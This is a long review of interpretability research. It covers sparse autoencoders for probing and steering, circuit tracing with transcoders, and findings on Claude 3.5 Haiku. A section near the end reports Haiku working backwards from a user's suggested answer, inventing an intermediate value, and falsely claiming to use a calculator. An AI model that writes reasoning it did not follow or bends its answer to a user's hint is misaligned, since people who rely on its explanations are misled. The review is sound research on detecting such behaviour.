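| SAE latent chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Choosing latents by their performance on the training examples instead of their labels raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so many concepts had a better latent than the one whose label named them. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the automatic labels, which often described single words and missed broader ideas, partly caused the SAEs' poor results. But even the better-chosen latents detected concepts only slightly better than counting words did, and they were no better for steering.

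Methods that detected well did not always steer well. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE latents. ReFT-r1 steers by adding a single direction, as the SAE method does, but it scored more than three times as high. The crudeness of adding a direction therefore can't be the only reason SAEs scored low, because much better directions existed than the ones their latents supplied.

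### The 2026 reply

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that poor labels had hurt the SAEs' results. They replaced the automatic labels with the tags that people give their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. For each tag, they looked for a latent that was active on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag but rarely active in other posts. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with little direct effect on the output, then kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag.

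On several forums, these latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in Wu and colleagues' tests. As a check, Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with 100 random latents under their published labels. The scores were about as low as before, so the improvement must have come mainly from choosing and labelling latents differently. The improvement also held at layer 17, which they had not used to tune their method.

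In one example with a good score, a model with an "alcohol" latent held high correctly translated "good evening" into French, then added a warning about excessive drinking. The judge gave 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe this kind of steering as "controlled damage" to the model.

Jørgensen and Hansen's result changes the explanation for the SAEs' low steering score more than it changes the ranking of methods. Some latents clearly affect the model as a good label predicts, but bad labels can hide this. Prompting still did better. The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because the two researchers selected the latents most likely to work, whereas LoRA's score was an average over 500 concepts without such filtering. They didn't rerun LoRA on the new, simpler labels. Prompting scored higher on these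 than on the old ones, and LoRA might have too.

They also suggest that Wu and colleagues used one steering strength for all latents. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept, so this is unlikely to explain the gap. The method failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well, so it is unclear how general the improvement is. It also needs labelled data, and someone with labelled posts about alcohol could instead use them to compute a difference in means or train ReFT-r1. Nobody has yet compared those methods on the same tags.

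### Finding errors in datasets

SAEs have done better when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. While preparing their harmful-intent data, Smith and colleagues found an SAE latent that responded to question marks and was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without learning anything about harm. They used the SAE to find and remove such differences before the main experiment. This probably helped the linear probe too, which might otherwise have learned the same accidental patterns and generalised worse.

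Kantamneni and colleagues found two more cases. In a collection of human and ChatGPT writing, a latent that responded mostly to punctuation was a good detector of machine text, because the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. In CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, one latent's predictions often differed from the labels and seemed to be correct. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25 per cent of a sample of the labels. On those sentences, the single latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression.

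But the researchers could have made both discoveries with logistic regression. When they looked at the text that most strongly activated the ordinary probes, they found the same ungrammatical sentences and the same punctuation. The advantage of SAEs here is mostly convenience. Many latents already have labels and examples online, and a set of latents can separate independent patterns that a single probe mixes together.

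### Generating hypotheses

SAEs have a clearer advantage over other methods on larger collections of text. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025), Movva, Peng and colleagues looked for properties of a text that predict an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline. They trained an SAE on embeddings of whole passages and selected the latents that best predicted the outcome. A language model then described each selected latent in words. One resulting hypothesis was that headlines expressing surprise or shock get more engagement.

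This works only if the description predicts the outcome nearly as well as the latent does. Movva and colleagues proved a bound on how much can be lost. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without a property, with outcomes scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Then

S(description) ≥ S(latent) − δ

δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower of the shares of texts without the concept and without the latent)

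Suppose a latent is active on 5 per cent of headlines, and those headlines have an average outcome 0.30 higher than the rest. If its description has 90 per cent precision and recall, δ is 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105, so headlines that fit the description must average at least 0.19 higher. Poor descriptions give a bound too weak to be useful, which is one reason label quality matters.

Across headlines, speeches in Congress and restaurant reviews, 45 of this method's 60 hypotheses were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any of three other methods. It was also more than ten times faster and cheaper than recent methods that rely on language models throughout. A follow-up, *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026), lets researchers account for known factors when selecting latents, which should make it easier to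 find something new.

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B to compare collections of text, including other models' answers. They found, for instance, that xAI's Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models. Finding such differences with language models alone cost two to eight times as much. In a controlled test, they hid ten texts with unusual combinations of traits, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 others. The SAE recovered the combinations, while a language model that read the same texts found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.

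Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use this pattern to reconcile the good and bad results. In probing, steering and unlearning, people specify a concept beforehand and need a tool to act on it. An SAE is at a disadvantage there because its reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation. In hypothesis generation, researchers are looking for the concept, and the SAE gives them a long list of candidates. Its errors also do less harm. If a latent misses half of the headlines that express surprise, researchers can still read its description, relabel the headlines and test the hypothesis without the latent.

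This is a sensible guide to where SAEs are useful, but it doesn't support using them to reverse-engineer a model. The studies by Movva and by Jiang and colleagues use SAEs to learn about text, which need not be connected to the model the SAE was trained on. A list of candidates can also be useful when it is far from complete. The boundary isn't strict either, since finding the dataset errors was a discovery task and ordinary probes found them too.

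### Whether the tasks were fair tests

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected to the conclusions that Google DeepMind's team drew from its probing experiment. He argued that even if an SAE perfectly decomposed activations into understandable parts, a probe on a few of those parts might not generalise much better than an ordinary one. The experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts. That could be false however good the SAE is, so a negative result would count against interpretability in general at least as much as against SAEs.

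Marks thought researchers had been poor at choosing tasks where interpretability had a realistic chance of helping. He preferred tests in which people use their understanding of the latents, for example by reading the labels and excluding the misleading ones. He thought the most promising cases were those where no available data separates the behaviour researchers want from the behaviour they don't. In an earlier study, he and others had removed the influence of gender from a classifier that predicted people's professions, without labelled data that separated gender from profession. He acknowledged that this result was less impressive because deleting gendered words had since turned out to work well on the same task.

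One of the Google DeepMind authors replied that the probing experiment was only one reason the team had given basic SAE research a lower priority. Several practical tests had failed, SAEs had shown other faults such as absorption and missing features, and the few successes seemed contrived or involved discovery. The author would have accepted a result slightly below the linear probe's, but a large gap suggested that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts. The author agreed that the tasks could be much better chosen and asked for suggestions.

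Marks's objection is strong against the probes on a few latents, and the team had already conceded much of it. It is weaker against the probes on the full reconstruction, which could use everything the SAE preserved and didn't depend on any assumption about how many concepts make up harmful intent. Those probes still did worse on unfamiliar prompts, so at least part of the failure comes from the SAE rather than the choice of task.

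## How circuit tracing works

Circuit tracing is Anthropic's method for finding out how a model gets from one latent to the next, which even a perfect list of latents would not show. It replaces part of the model with a sparse network whose connections are easier to follow, then uses that network to explain one output at a time.

### Why SAE latents don't form a circuit

Suppose one SAE describes the activations going into an MLP and another describes those coming out. A latent for Polish surnames is active in the first SAE, and an unlabelled latent is active in the second. No single weight connects the two latents. Each latent's direction usually mixes many neurons, and every neuron applies a non-linear function, so the surname latent's effect on the unlabelled one depends on everything else in the input activation.

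A researcher can still delete the surname latent on one prompt and see whether the later latent turns off. But as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, the answer holds only for that prompt. English surnames might activate the later latent too, and Polish surnames might not activate it on other prompts. Averaging over many prompts gives a more general answer but hides how much the connection mattered on each one.

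In activation patching, an earlier method, researchers run a model on two prompts, copy an activation from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. Each test requires another run, and the parts tested were often whole attention heads or MLP layers, which have many unrelated functions. Attribution patching takes less compute because it uses gradients to estimate the effects of many such swaps at once. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) extended this approach to SAE latents, so people could label the parts of a circuit. But a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, and an MLP may respond quite differently to a large one. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) describes gradient-based estimates as faster but lower in quality.

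### Transcoders

A transcoder gets around the MLP by standing in for it. An SAE rebuilds the same activation it receives, whereas a transcoder receives the MLP's input x and predicts the MLP's output y:

a = ReLU(Ex + b)

ŷ = Da + d

loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …)

Here a lists the strengths of the latents, and b and d are constants. As in an SAE, each latent has a row of E and a column of D. The column is now the direction it adds to the residual stream. Suppose latent s is in an early layer and latent t in a later one. At the same token, the direct contribution of s to t is

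(strength of s) × (column of D for s · row of E for t)

The dot product in the second bracket depends only on trained weights, so only the strength of s varies from prompt to prompt.

Transcoder latents don't seem harder to interpret than SAE latents. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random latents of each kind from one layer of Pythia 410M, without knowing which were which. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents. Transcoders also balanced sparsity against accuracy at least as well as SAEs on three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, although the team tuned the learning rate only for transcoders.

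The researchers also tried to work out what a latent responds to without reading any text that activates it. For one latent in GPT-2 Small, they looked only at the connection weights and at how strongly earlier latents activated on prompts whose words they kept hidden. The connections led back to latents for semicolons, surnames, opening brackets and years such as 1973. They guessed that the latent was active on semicolons in academic citations that list several works, and confirmed this when they read the text. This is a harder test than labelling a latent from its examples, because the researchers had to settle on an explanation before seeing the text.

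### Cross-layer transcoders

With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same concept can appear many times. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". One likely reason for such chains is that the residual stream grows with depth in many models. Each layer rescales the stream to a standard size before reading it, so old information fades unless later layers write it again.

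A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can represent such a chain with one latent, which reads at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If xₗ is the residual stream that layer l reads, the latents at that layer have the strengths

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

The CLT predicts the layer's MLP output by adding up what the latents at this layer and all earlier ones write to it:

ŷₗ = D₁ₗa₁ + D₂ₗa₂ + … + Dₗₗaₗ

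For layer 3, for example, D₁₃ holds the directions that latents from layer 1 write there. Training minimises

loss = Σ ‖yₗ − ŷₗ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c × wᵢ × aᵢ)

The first sum runs over layers and the second over all latents. wᵢ is the length of the vector formed by joining the directions latent i writes to all layers, and researchers choose the constants λ and c. Because tanh rises from 0 towards 1, a latent adds at most λ to the loss, however strongly it activates. This makes the penalty closer to a count of active latents than the L1 penalty is. As in some SAEs, including wᵢ stops training from lowering the penalty by rescaling alone.

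Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. On an analogy about capitals, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. In August 2025, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and co-authors from several organisations reported that CLTs generally did better than per-layer transcoders on GPT-2, though not dramatically, even with the same number of parameters. A drawback of the shorter paths is that a CLT may compress into one step what the original model does in several.

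### Building the replacement model

Circuit tracing first replaces the outputs of all the MLPs with the CLT's predictions and leaves attention unchanged. The resulting "replacement model" can run by itself, but small errors in the residual stream build up from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on passages where the original 18-layer model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, which excludes the easiest cases. With the largest CLT, the replacement model's top token matched the original's about 50 per cent of the time.

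This is a demanding test, since an error at any layer can change the answer. On text of moderate difficulty, the replacement model gives a different answer from the original model about half the time. The interpretability company Goodfire built its own version for GPT-2 Small. Its paper *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59 per cent agreement using about 590,000 latents, though for a smaller model.

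To explain a particular prompt, researchers need a closer match to the original model. They run the original model on the prompt, record how much weight each attention head gives to each earlier position and the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream when rescaling it, and then hold these values fixed. Calculating the attention weights is non-linear, but once they are fixed, moving information from one position to another is multiplication by a constant matrix. Rescaling likewise becomes division by a constant.

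Finally, Ameisen and colleagues add an error term at every layer and token, equal to the original MLP's output minus the CLT's prediction. If one entry of the true output is 2.0 and the CLT predicts 1.7, the error term adds 0.3. With these terms added, every activation and output score equals the original's. They call the resulting model the local replacement model.

The exact match isn't evidence that the CLT is good, because the error terms supply whatever the CLT fails to predict. A CLT that always predicted zero would match just as well. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the match also holds only for the prompt in question, since the error terms are specific to that prompt.

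### A worked edge

An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents at each position, the error terms and the most likely next tokens. An edge between two nodes is the direct effect of one on the other:

edge = (activation of the source) × (virtual weight from source to target)

The virtual weight sums the contributions of every route from the source to the target that doesn't pass through another latent. Some routes run along the residual stream, and others pass through attention heads, which can carry information from one token to another. For a CLT latent, the virtual weight also includes everything the latent writes at all the layers before the target. One backward pass through the model, with the non-linear parts held fixed, gives all the edges into a target.

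Suppose a target latent has a threshold of zero and receives input from latent A, latent B and an error term:

A: 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0

B: 3.0 × (−0.2) = −0.6

Error term: 0.4

Total: 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.8

The total is above zero, so the target is active with strength 0.8. Deleting A gives a predicted total of −0.2, which turns the target off. Deleting B instead raises the predicted total to 1.4. The error term supplies 0.4 of the total, but error terms have no incoming edges, so the source of that 0.4 can't be traced.

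The prediction of −0.2 assumes that B stays at 3.0. If A also activates B, deleting A might turn off B too, which would leave a total of 0.4 and keep the target active. Indirect effects like this are the main reason to test an attribution graph by experiment, and the graph represents them as chains of edges.

### From one prompt to the whole model

The part of a virtual weight that runs straight along the residual stream is the same for every prompt. Researchers could in principle use these fixed weights to draw one wiring diagram for the whole replacement model, but millions of latents share the stream and their directions overlap, which creates large weights between unrelated latents. Ameisen and colleagues sampled connections in the 18-layer model and checked them on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, a significant proportion joined latents that were never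 active together.

Their partial fix is to scale each weight V by how strongly the source and target are active together:

adjusted weight = V × (average of source × target) / (average of target)

For a latent that promotes the names of games, adjusting the weights replaced many unrelated connections with sensible ones. But if one latent always suppresses another, the two are never active together, so the adjusted weight between them is zero however important the connection is.

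Most circuit tracing studies single prompts. Lindsey and colleagues compare an attribution graph to an execution trace, the record of a single run of a program. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without directly showing its general method for adding two numbers.

### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, since roughly a hundred latents are active at each token. To decide which edges to keep, Ameisen and colleagues estimate how much each node influences the output. They take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the sum of the absolute values of all edges into the same target. In the worked example, the edges have sizes 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 2.0, so A's share is 0.5, B's is 0.3 and the error term's is 0.2. If the target's share of the output is 0.4, A's influence along this path is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

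A node's total influence is the sum over paths of every length. If P is the table of all the shares and I the identity matrix, the totals are

P + P² + P³ + … = (I − P)⁻¹ − I

By default, the team keeps the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98 per cent of what remains. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. The measure of influence ignores whether inputs are positive or negative, so two large inputs that cancel each other out will both seem important.

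A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so researchers group similar ones by hand into "supernodes". Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". Three latents were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or with different capitalisation. The team grouped them into one supernode because only the first letter matters for the acronym and all three promote the same later latents.

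Grouping also helps with feature splitting, where narrow latents replace a general one. The team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Clustering algorithms couldn't produce all the groups the team needed, so the grouping depends heavily on the researchers' judgement. On two-digit addition, where the researchers could check every possible input, they also found that they had mislabelled many latents after reading ordinary examples. The simple diagrams in the published case studies are therefore partly the researchers' summaries, and the team deliberately did not measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams explain.

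### Testing a graph on the original model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so researchers have to check it against the original model. They choose a range of layers, calculate what the MLPs there would output if a latent had a different strength, and hold those outputs fixed while the rest of the model runs. Holding them fixed avoids counting the latent's effect twice. This could happen if researchers added the latent's direction at every layer, because what it writes at layer 3 may already be a consequence of what it writes at layer 2.

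In the acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the signs of the latents for "Digital". This weakened the latents that promote words beginning with D and those that promote "DA", as expected from the graph.

Part of such a result is almost guaranteed. Suppose that in the graph, A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a token. As long as attention stays fixed, suppressing A will lower B by roughly the predicted amount, because the edge between them comes directly from the weights. Only the effects on C and the token really test the explanation. The team also changed whole groups of latents at once, typically reported the range of layers with the largest effect, and often had to push latents to negative multiples of their original strength. A successful experiment therefore supports the rough shape of the explanation much more than the exact numbers on the graph's edges.

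The March 2025 paper also reported broader measurements:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Top token of the replacement model matches the original's (18-layer model) | About 50% of test prompts |
| Reconstruction error of the largest CLT, 18-layer model | About 11.5%, with 88 latents active per token |
| Reconstruction error of the largest CLT, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7%, with 235 latents active per token |
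| Rank correlation between one latent's influence on another in the graph and the effect of deleting it | 0.72, over 20 prompts |
| Similarity between the local replacement model's and the original's response to a change, one layer later | Cosine similarity of about 0.8; normalised squared error of about 0.4 |

The correlation of 0.72 means that the graphs are a fairly good guide to which connections matter most. The last row shows that the two models respond in similar directions one layer after a change, but their responses diverge considerably over further layers, especially in size. Explanations that depend on long chains of latents therefore need more experimental support than those that depend on short chains.

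Two other scores measure how much of a graph consists of error terms. The completeness score is the share of a node's input that doesn't come from error terms, averaged across nodes and weighted by influence. The target in the worked example would score 0.8. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only the influence on the output that traces all the way back to the prompt's tokens. On one representative prompt, the graph from a CLT scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders. Even with the CLT, more than a third of the influence on the output began at error terms. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, reported scores of about 0.95 and 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, but these are small models. They also tried training CLTs to improve the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable.

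### Explaining where attention looks

Holding attention fixed leaves out a large part of what a transformer does. A graph can show what information an attention head moved, but not why the head took it from that position. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where this made their graphs essentially useless. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph had an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, which showed that the model copied the name but not how it picked out that word.

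In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to cover this. An attention head compares the residual stream at the current position, q, with the stream at each earlier position, k. In the standard design, it gives each pair a score:

score = qᵀWk

W is a matrix of the head's weights, and a higher score means more attention to that position. If SAEs describe both streams as sums of latents, researchers can multiply out the score into one term for each pair of latents, plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors:

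term = (strength at q) × (strength at k) × (uᵀWv)

where u and v are the directions of the two latents. With strengths of 2 and 3 and a value of 0.5 for the last bracket, the pair adds 3 to the score. If either latent is absent, the pair adds nothing.

On the Aunt Sally prompt, an early set of attention heads records at the first "Sally" that the previous word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, Kamath and colleagues selected 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads. On the "Sally" token, they suppressed the latents for the name of an aunt or uncle, but only in the calculation of those heads' attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

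The scores explain where a head attends but not which edges in the graph depend on that head. This is hard to work out with transcoders because information can pass through a different sequence of heads on each route between two distant layers, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. Kamath and colleagues solved this by going back to SAEs. They placed one on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers, so each route passes through at most one head. They could then calculate how much each head contributes to an edge. However, this brings back the problem transcoders were meant to solve, because the effects through MLPs are no longer linear. Those edges may therefore be harder to interpret or apply only to the prompt being studied.

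They had also tried keeping transcoders and adding sparse replacements for the attention layers, but reconstruction errors accumulated and dominated the graphs. Error terms remained a problem with SAEs. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the team found that the relevant heads respond to latents that mark a correct answer, but error terms hid part of how the model had recognised the right year.

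The method explains a head's scores better than it explains where the head finally attends. How much a head attends to one position also depends on the scores of all the others, so a full explanation would include why the other positions scored lower. Kamath and colleagues could inspect the scores for those positions, but had no automatic way to find the important ones. Many models also add information about word order when a head compares positions, and this information isn't in the residual stream.

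Outside Anthropic, most published work has used the March 2025 method. Anthropic released software for it that May (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Hanna and colleagues' version handles open models of up to 14 billion parameters. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied the method to a Gemma 3 model that takes images as well as text, using per-layer transcoders and fixed attention. Draye and colleagues' 2026 software also holds attention fixed, and they list explaining attention as an important next step.

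An alternative approach replaces attention layers the way transcoders replace MLPs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) trains a substitute, called Lorsa, with far more heads than the original layer. Only a few heads are active on each token, and each writes along a single direction, much as a latent does. Neuronpedia (2026) offers a public tool that generates attribution graphs with Lorsa and traces attention scores, so people outside the labs can now study both parts of a transformer layer.

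## What circuit tracing has found

Anthropic published its circuit-tracing method and first large set of results in March 2025. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) described ten investigations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's small commercial model. The researchers built attribution graphs for selected outputs and tested them by changing groups of latents in the original model.

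### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then to its capital. A model could instead have memorised that "Austin" tends to follow "capital" and "Dallas".

Lindsey and colleagues sorted the important latents into six groups. Three groups represented the words "Dallas", "state" and "capital". A fourth contained latents for Texan subjects, such as the state's law and government, but none specific to Dallas or Austin. The last two groups affected the output. The "say a capital" group promoted the names of capital cities in general, and the "say Austin" group promoted that one name. One latent in the "say Austin" group was active on landmarks across central Texas, but the team labelled it by the token it promoted most.

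In the graph, the Dallas group activated the Texas group, with some help from "state", while "capital" activated "say a capital". The Texas and "say a capital" groups then promoted "Austin", both directly and through "say Austin". A direct edge also ran from Dallas to Austin, so the model seemed to use a memorised shortcut as well as the two steps.

To test this, the team set one group of latents at a time to −2 times its normal strength. They also tried replacing Texas with other places. For California, they ran the prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and noted which latents represented the state. They then activated those latents in the Dallas prompt while suppressing the Texas ones.

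| Change to the Dallas prompt | Most likely next word |
|---|---|
| None | Austin (98%) |
| Suppress "Dallas" | Albany (34%), Sacramento (33%) |
| Suppress "capital" | Texas (66%) |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Texas (76%) |
| Suppress "Texas" | No clear favourite; Austin falls to 6% |
| Suppress "state" | Austin (91%) |
| Replace Texas with California | Sacramento (97%) |
| Replace Texas with Georgia | Atlanta (78%) |
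| Replace Texas with British Columbia | Victoria (92%) |
| Replace Texas with China | Beijing (66%) |
| Replace Texas with the Byzantine Empire | Constantinople (93%) |

Suppressing "Dallas" switched off the Texas group but barely affected "say a capital", so the model still named state capitals, though the wrong ones. Replacing the Texas group with a California one gives the strongest evidence, because the model then answered "Sacramento" even though the prompt still contained "Dallas" and the shortcut from Dallas still favoured Austin. On this prompt, the Texas step therefore matters much more than the shortcut.

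The replacements also had to be amplified, to twice their normal strength for the two American states and eight times for the other three places. Lindsey and colleagues suggested that places other than US states fit less naturally into this circuit.

A medical example had the same structure. The researchers gave Haiku a description of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check for. Haiku answered with visual disturbances. In the graph, the patient's details activated latents for preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication not named in the prompt, and those latents activated others for the condition's other symptoms. Latents for gallbladder and bile-duct disorders were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia latents, Haiku's answer changed to decreased appetite, a symptom of gallbladder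 disease.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph traced the final word back to the line break before the second line. There, latents for the rhyming sound activated latents for "rabbit" and "habit", which later promoted the final word. These were the ordinary latents for the two words, not ones specific to planning. The researchers had expected the model to find a rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line.

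When the line was fixed up to "starving", the model gave "rabbit" an 81 per cent probability of being the next word. Suppressing the "rabbit" latents at the line break raised the probability of "habit" to 95 per cent. When the model wrote more of the line itself, the suppression also changed the earlier words and the line's structure, producing "His hunger was a powerful habit". Suppressing the latents for both words and activating one for "green" made 73 per cent of newly written lines end in "green". This kind of steering worked only at the line break.

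In a random sample of 25 poems, activating a chosen word made the line end with that word 70 per cent of the time. However, the team found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The transcoder may have lacked latents for the other words, or the model may not always plan. "Planning" here means only that the model represents a possible last word before it starts the line, and that this affects the words leading up to it. The experiments don't show that it plans any further ahead.

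### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku adds two-digit numbers along parallel paths. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the answer. Latents for "about 36" and "about 60" activate a latent for sums near 92. Another path handles only the last digits. It has a latent that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that promotes answers ending in 5. Together, the two paths lead to 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

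The researchers identified these roles by plotting each latent's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Latents that depend on the total appear as diagonal stripes, and those that depend on one of the numbers appear as horizontal or vertical stripes. The latent for 6 and 9 appears as a regular grid of dots.

The same latent was active in texts that contain no written sum. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The journal started in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995, which again adds numbers ending in 9 and 6. After the initial "1", Haiku normally gave "995" a probability of 98.6 per cent. When the team suppressed the latent, "997" became the most likely ending. When they replaced it with the latent for 9 and 9, whose sum ends in 8, the model predicted "998" with 67 per cent probability. This is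 good evidence that the model reuses the latent to add numbers in different contexts, and that the latent doesn't only respond to the format of arithmetic problems.

When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Haiku described the method taught in schools, including carrying the 1. The graph for its answer showed that it had used the parallel paths instead. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, separately from learning to do arithmetic.

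### Opposites in three languages

The team asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three graphs, latents for smallness and for opposites led to latents for largeness, while separate latents tracked the language and selected the right word. Of the 27 latents in the groups the team called multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three graphs after pruning.

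The researchers could change each part independently. When they replaced the latents for opposites with latents for synonyms taken from an English prompt, Haiku gave words for "little" or "tiny" in the language of each prompt. This worked only when the synonym latents were set to about four times their normal strength. Replacing the latents for "small" with those for "hot" produced words for "cold", and replacing the language latents changed the language of the answer.

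To check whether sharing is common, Lindsey and colleagues compared the latents active on paragraphs and on their translations. A paragraph and its translation shared more latents than unrelated paragraphs did, especially in the middle layers. Haiku shared more latents across languages than a smaller model did, and the difference between the models was largest for pairs of languages with different scripts. English still had a special role, because the shared latents were often more strongly connected to English output words than to words in other languages.

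The graphs left out one important step. The latents for opposites seem to turn "small" into "large" by changing which tokens the attention heads attend to, but the March 2025 method holds attention patterns fixed, so its graphs can't show this change.

### Declining to answer about unknown names

When asked in a chat which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays, Haiku apologises. When the same question is posed as an unfinished sentence outside a chat, it completes the sentence with "Pickleball". In the graph for the chat answer, the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" latents, so declining is the default. For Michael Jordan, latents that represent him activate a "known answer" group, which suppresses the "can't answer" group and lets the model reply "Basketball".

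When the team activated "known answer" on the Batkin question at five times its strength, the probability that Haiku would begin an apology fell from 99.7 per cent to 9 per cent, and the most likely answer became "Chess". Strongly activating "can't answer" on the Jordan question made an apology the most likely reply, at 54 per cent.

One test failed to confirm the graph, which showed "unknown name" latents promoting "can't answer". Activating these latents at 20 times their strength for Jordan left the probability of "Basketball" at 99 per cent. The other tests also needed large changes in strength, so the researchers concluded they had found only part of the mechanism.

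The team used the same circuit to study a natural error. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. The "known answer" latents were weakly active, probably because the model recognised his name, although it didn't have the fact it needed. When the team suppressed these latents strongly enough, Haiku declined to name a paper. This explains one false answer, but others could have different causes.

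### Written reasoning that did not match the computation

Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not describe how they reached the answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down. The prompt said the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku can't calculate this cosine directly, but it wrote that the value was about 0.8, which gives an answer of 4.

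The graph showed the model working backwards from the user's answer. Latents for the user's 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 activated latents for 4 divided by 5, which promoted the digit 8. Suppressing the latents for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model's answer away from 0.8. When the team changed the user's answer to 1, 2 and 3, the model wrote cosines of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The true cosine is about 0.755, so the right final answer is 3, but the model still made up the cosine of 0.6 when the user gave that answer.

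For comparison, the researchers replaced the cosine with the square root of 0.64. The graph then contained latents for taking the square root of 64, and Haiku gave the correct answer whatever the user suggested. When the researchers kept the cosine but suggested no answer, Haiku wrote that it was using a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph contained no sign of a calculation, but this is weaker evidence because graphs leave out part of what the model does.

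Anyone could have exposed the problem without looking inside the model, by changing the suggested answer and comparing the replies. The graph also showed the particular steps by which the hint affected the reply, but not why the model used the hint. The researchers had a good idea of what they would find, so the example is weak evidence of how well the method would detect false reasoning that nobody suspected.

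### Insight on a quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they said the share was hard to quantify precisely. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in these they described only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The team listed the kinds of prompt on which the method usually fails. It explains one output token at a time, so it suits reasoning with a single decisive token better than an argument spread over paragraphs. The team hadn't applied it to prompts of more than about a hundred tokens. In long chains of internal steps, the method loses information at each step. The transcoder may have no latents for unusual names or wording, which leaves mostly error terms. The graphs also rarely explain why a model did not do something, because they leave out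 inactive latents.

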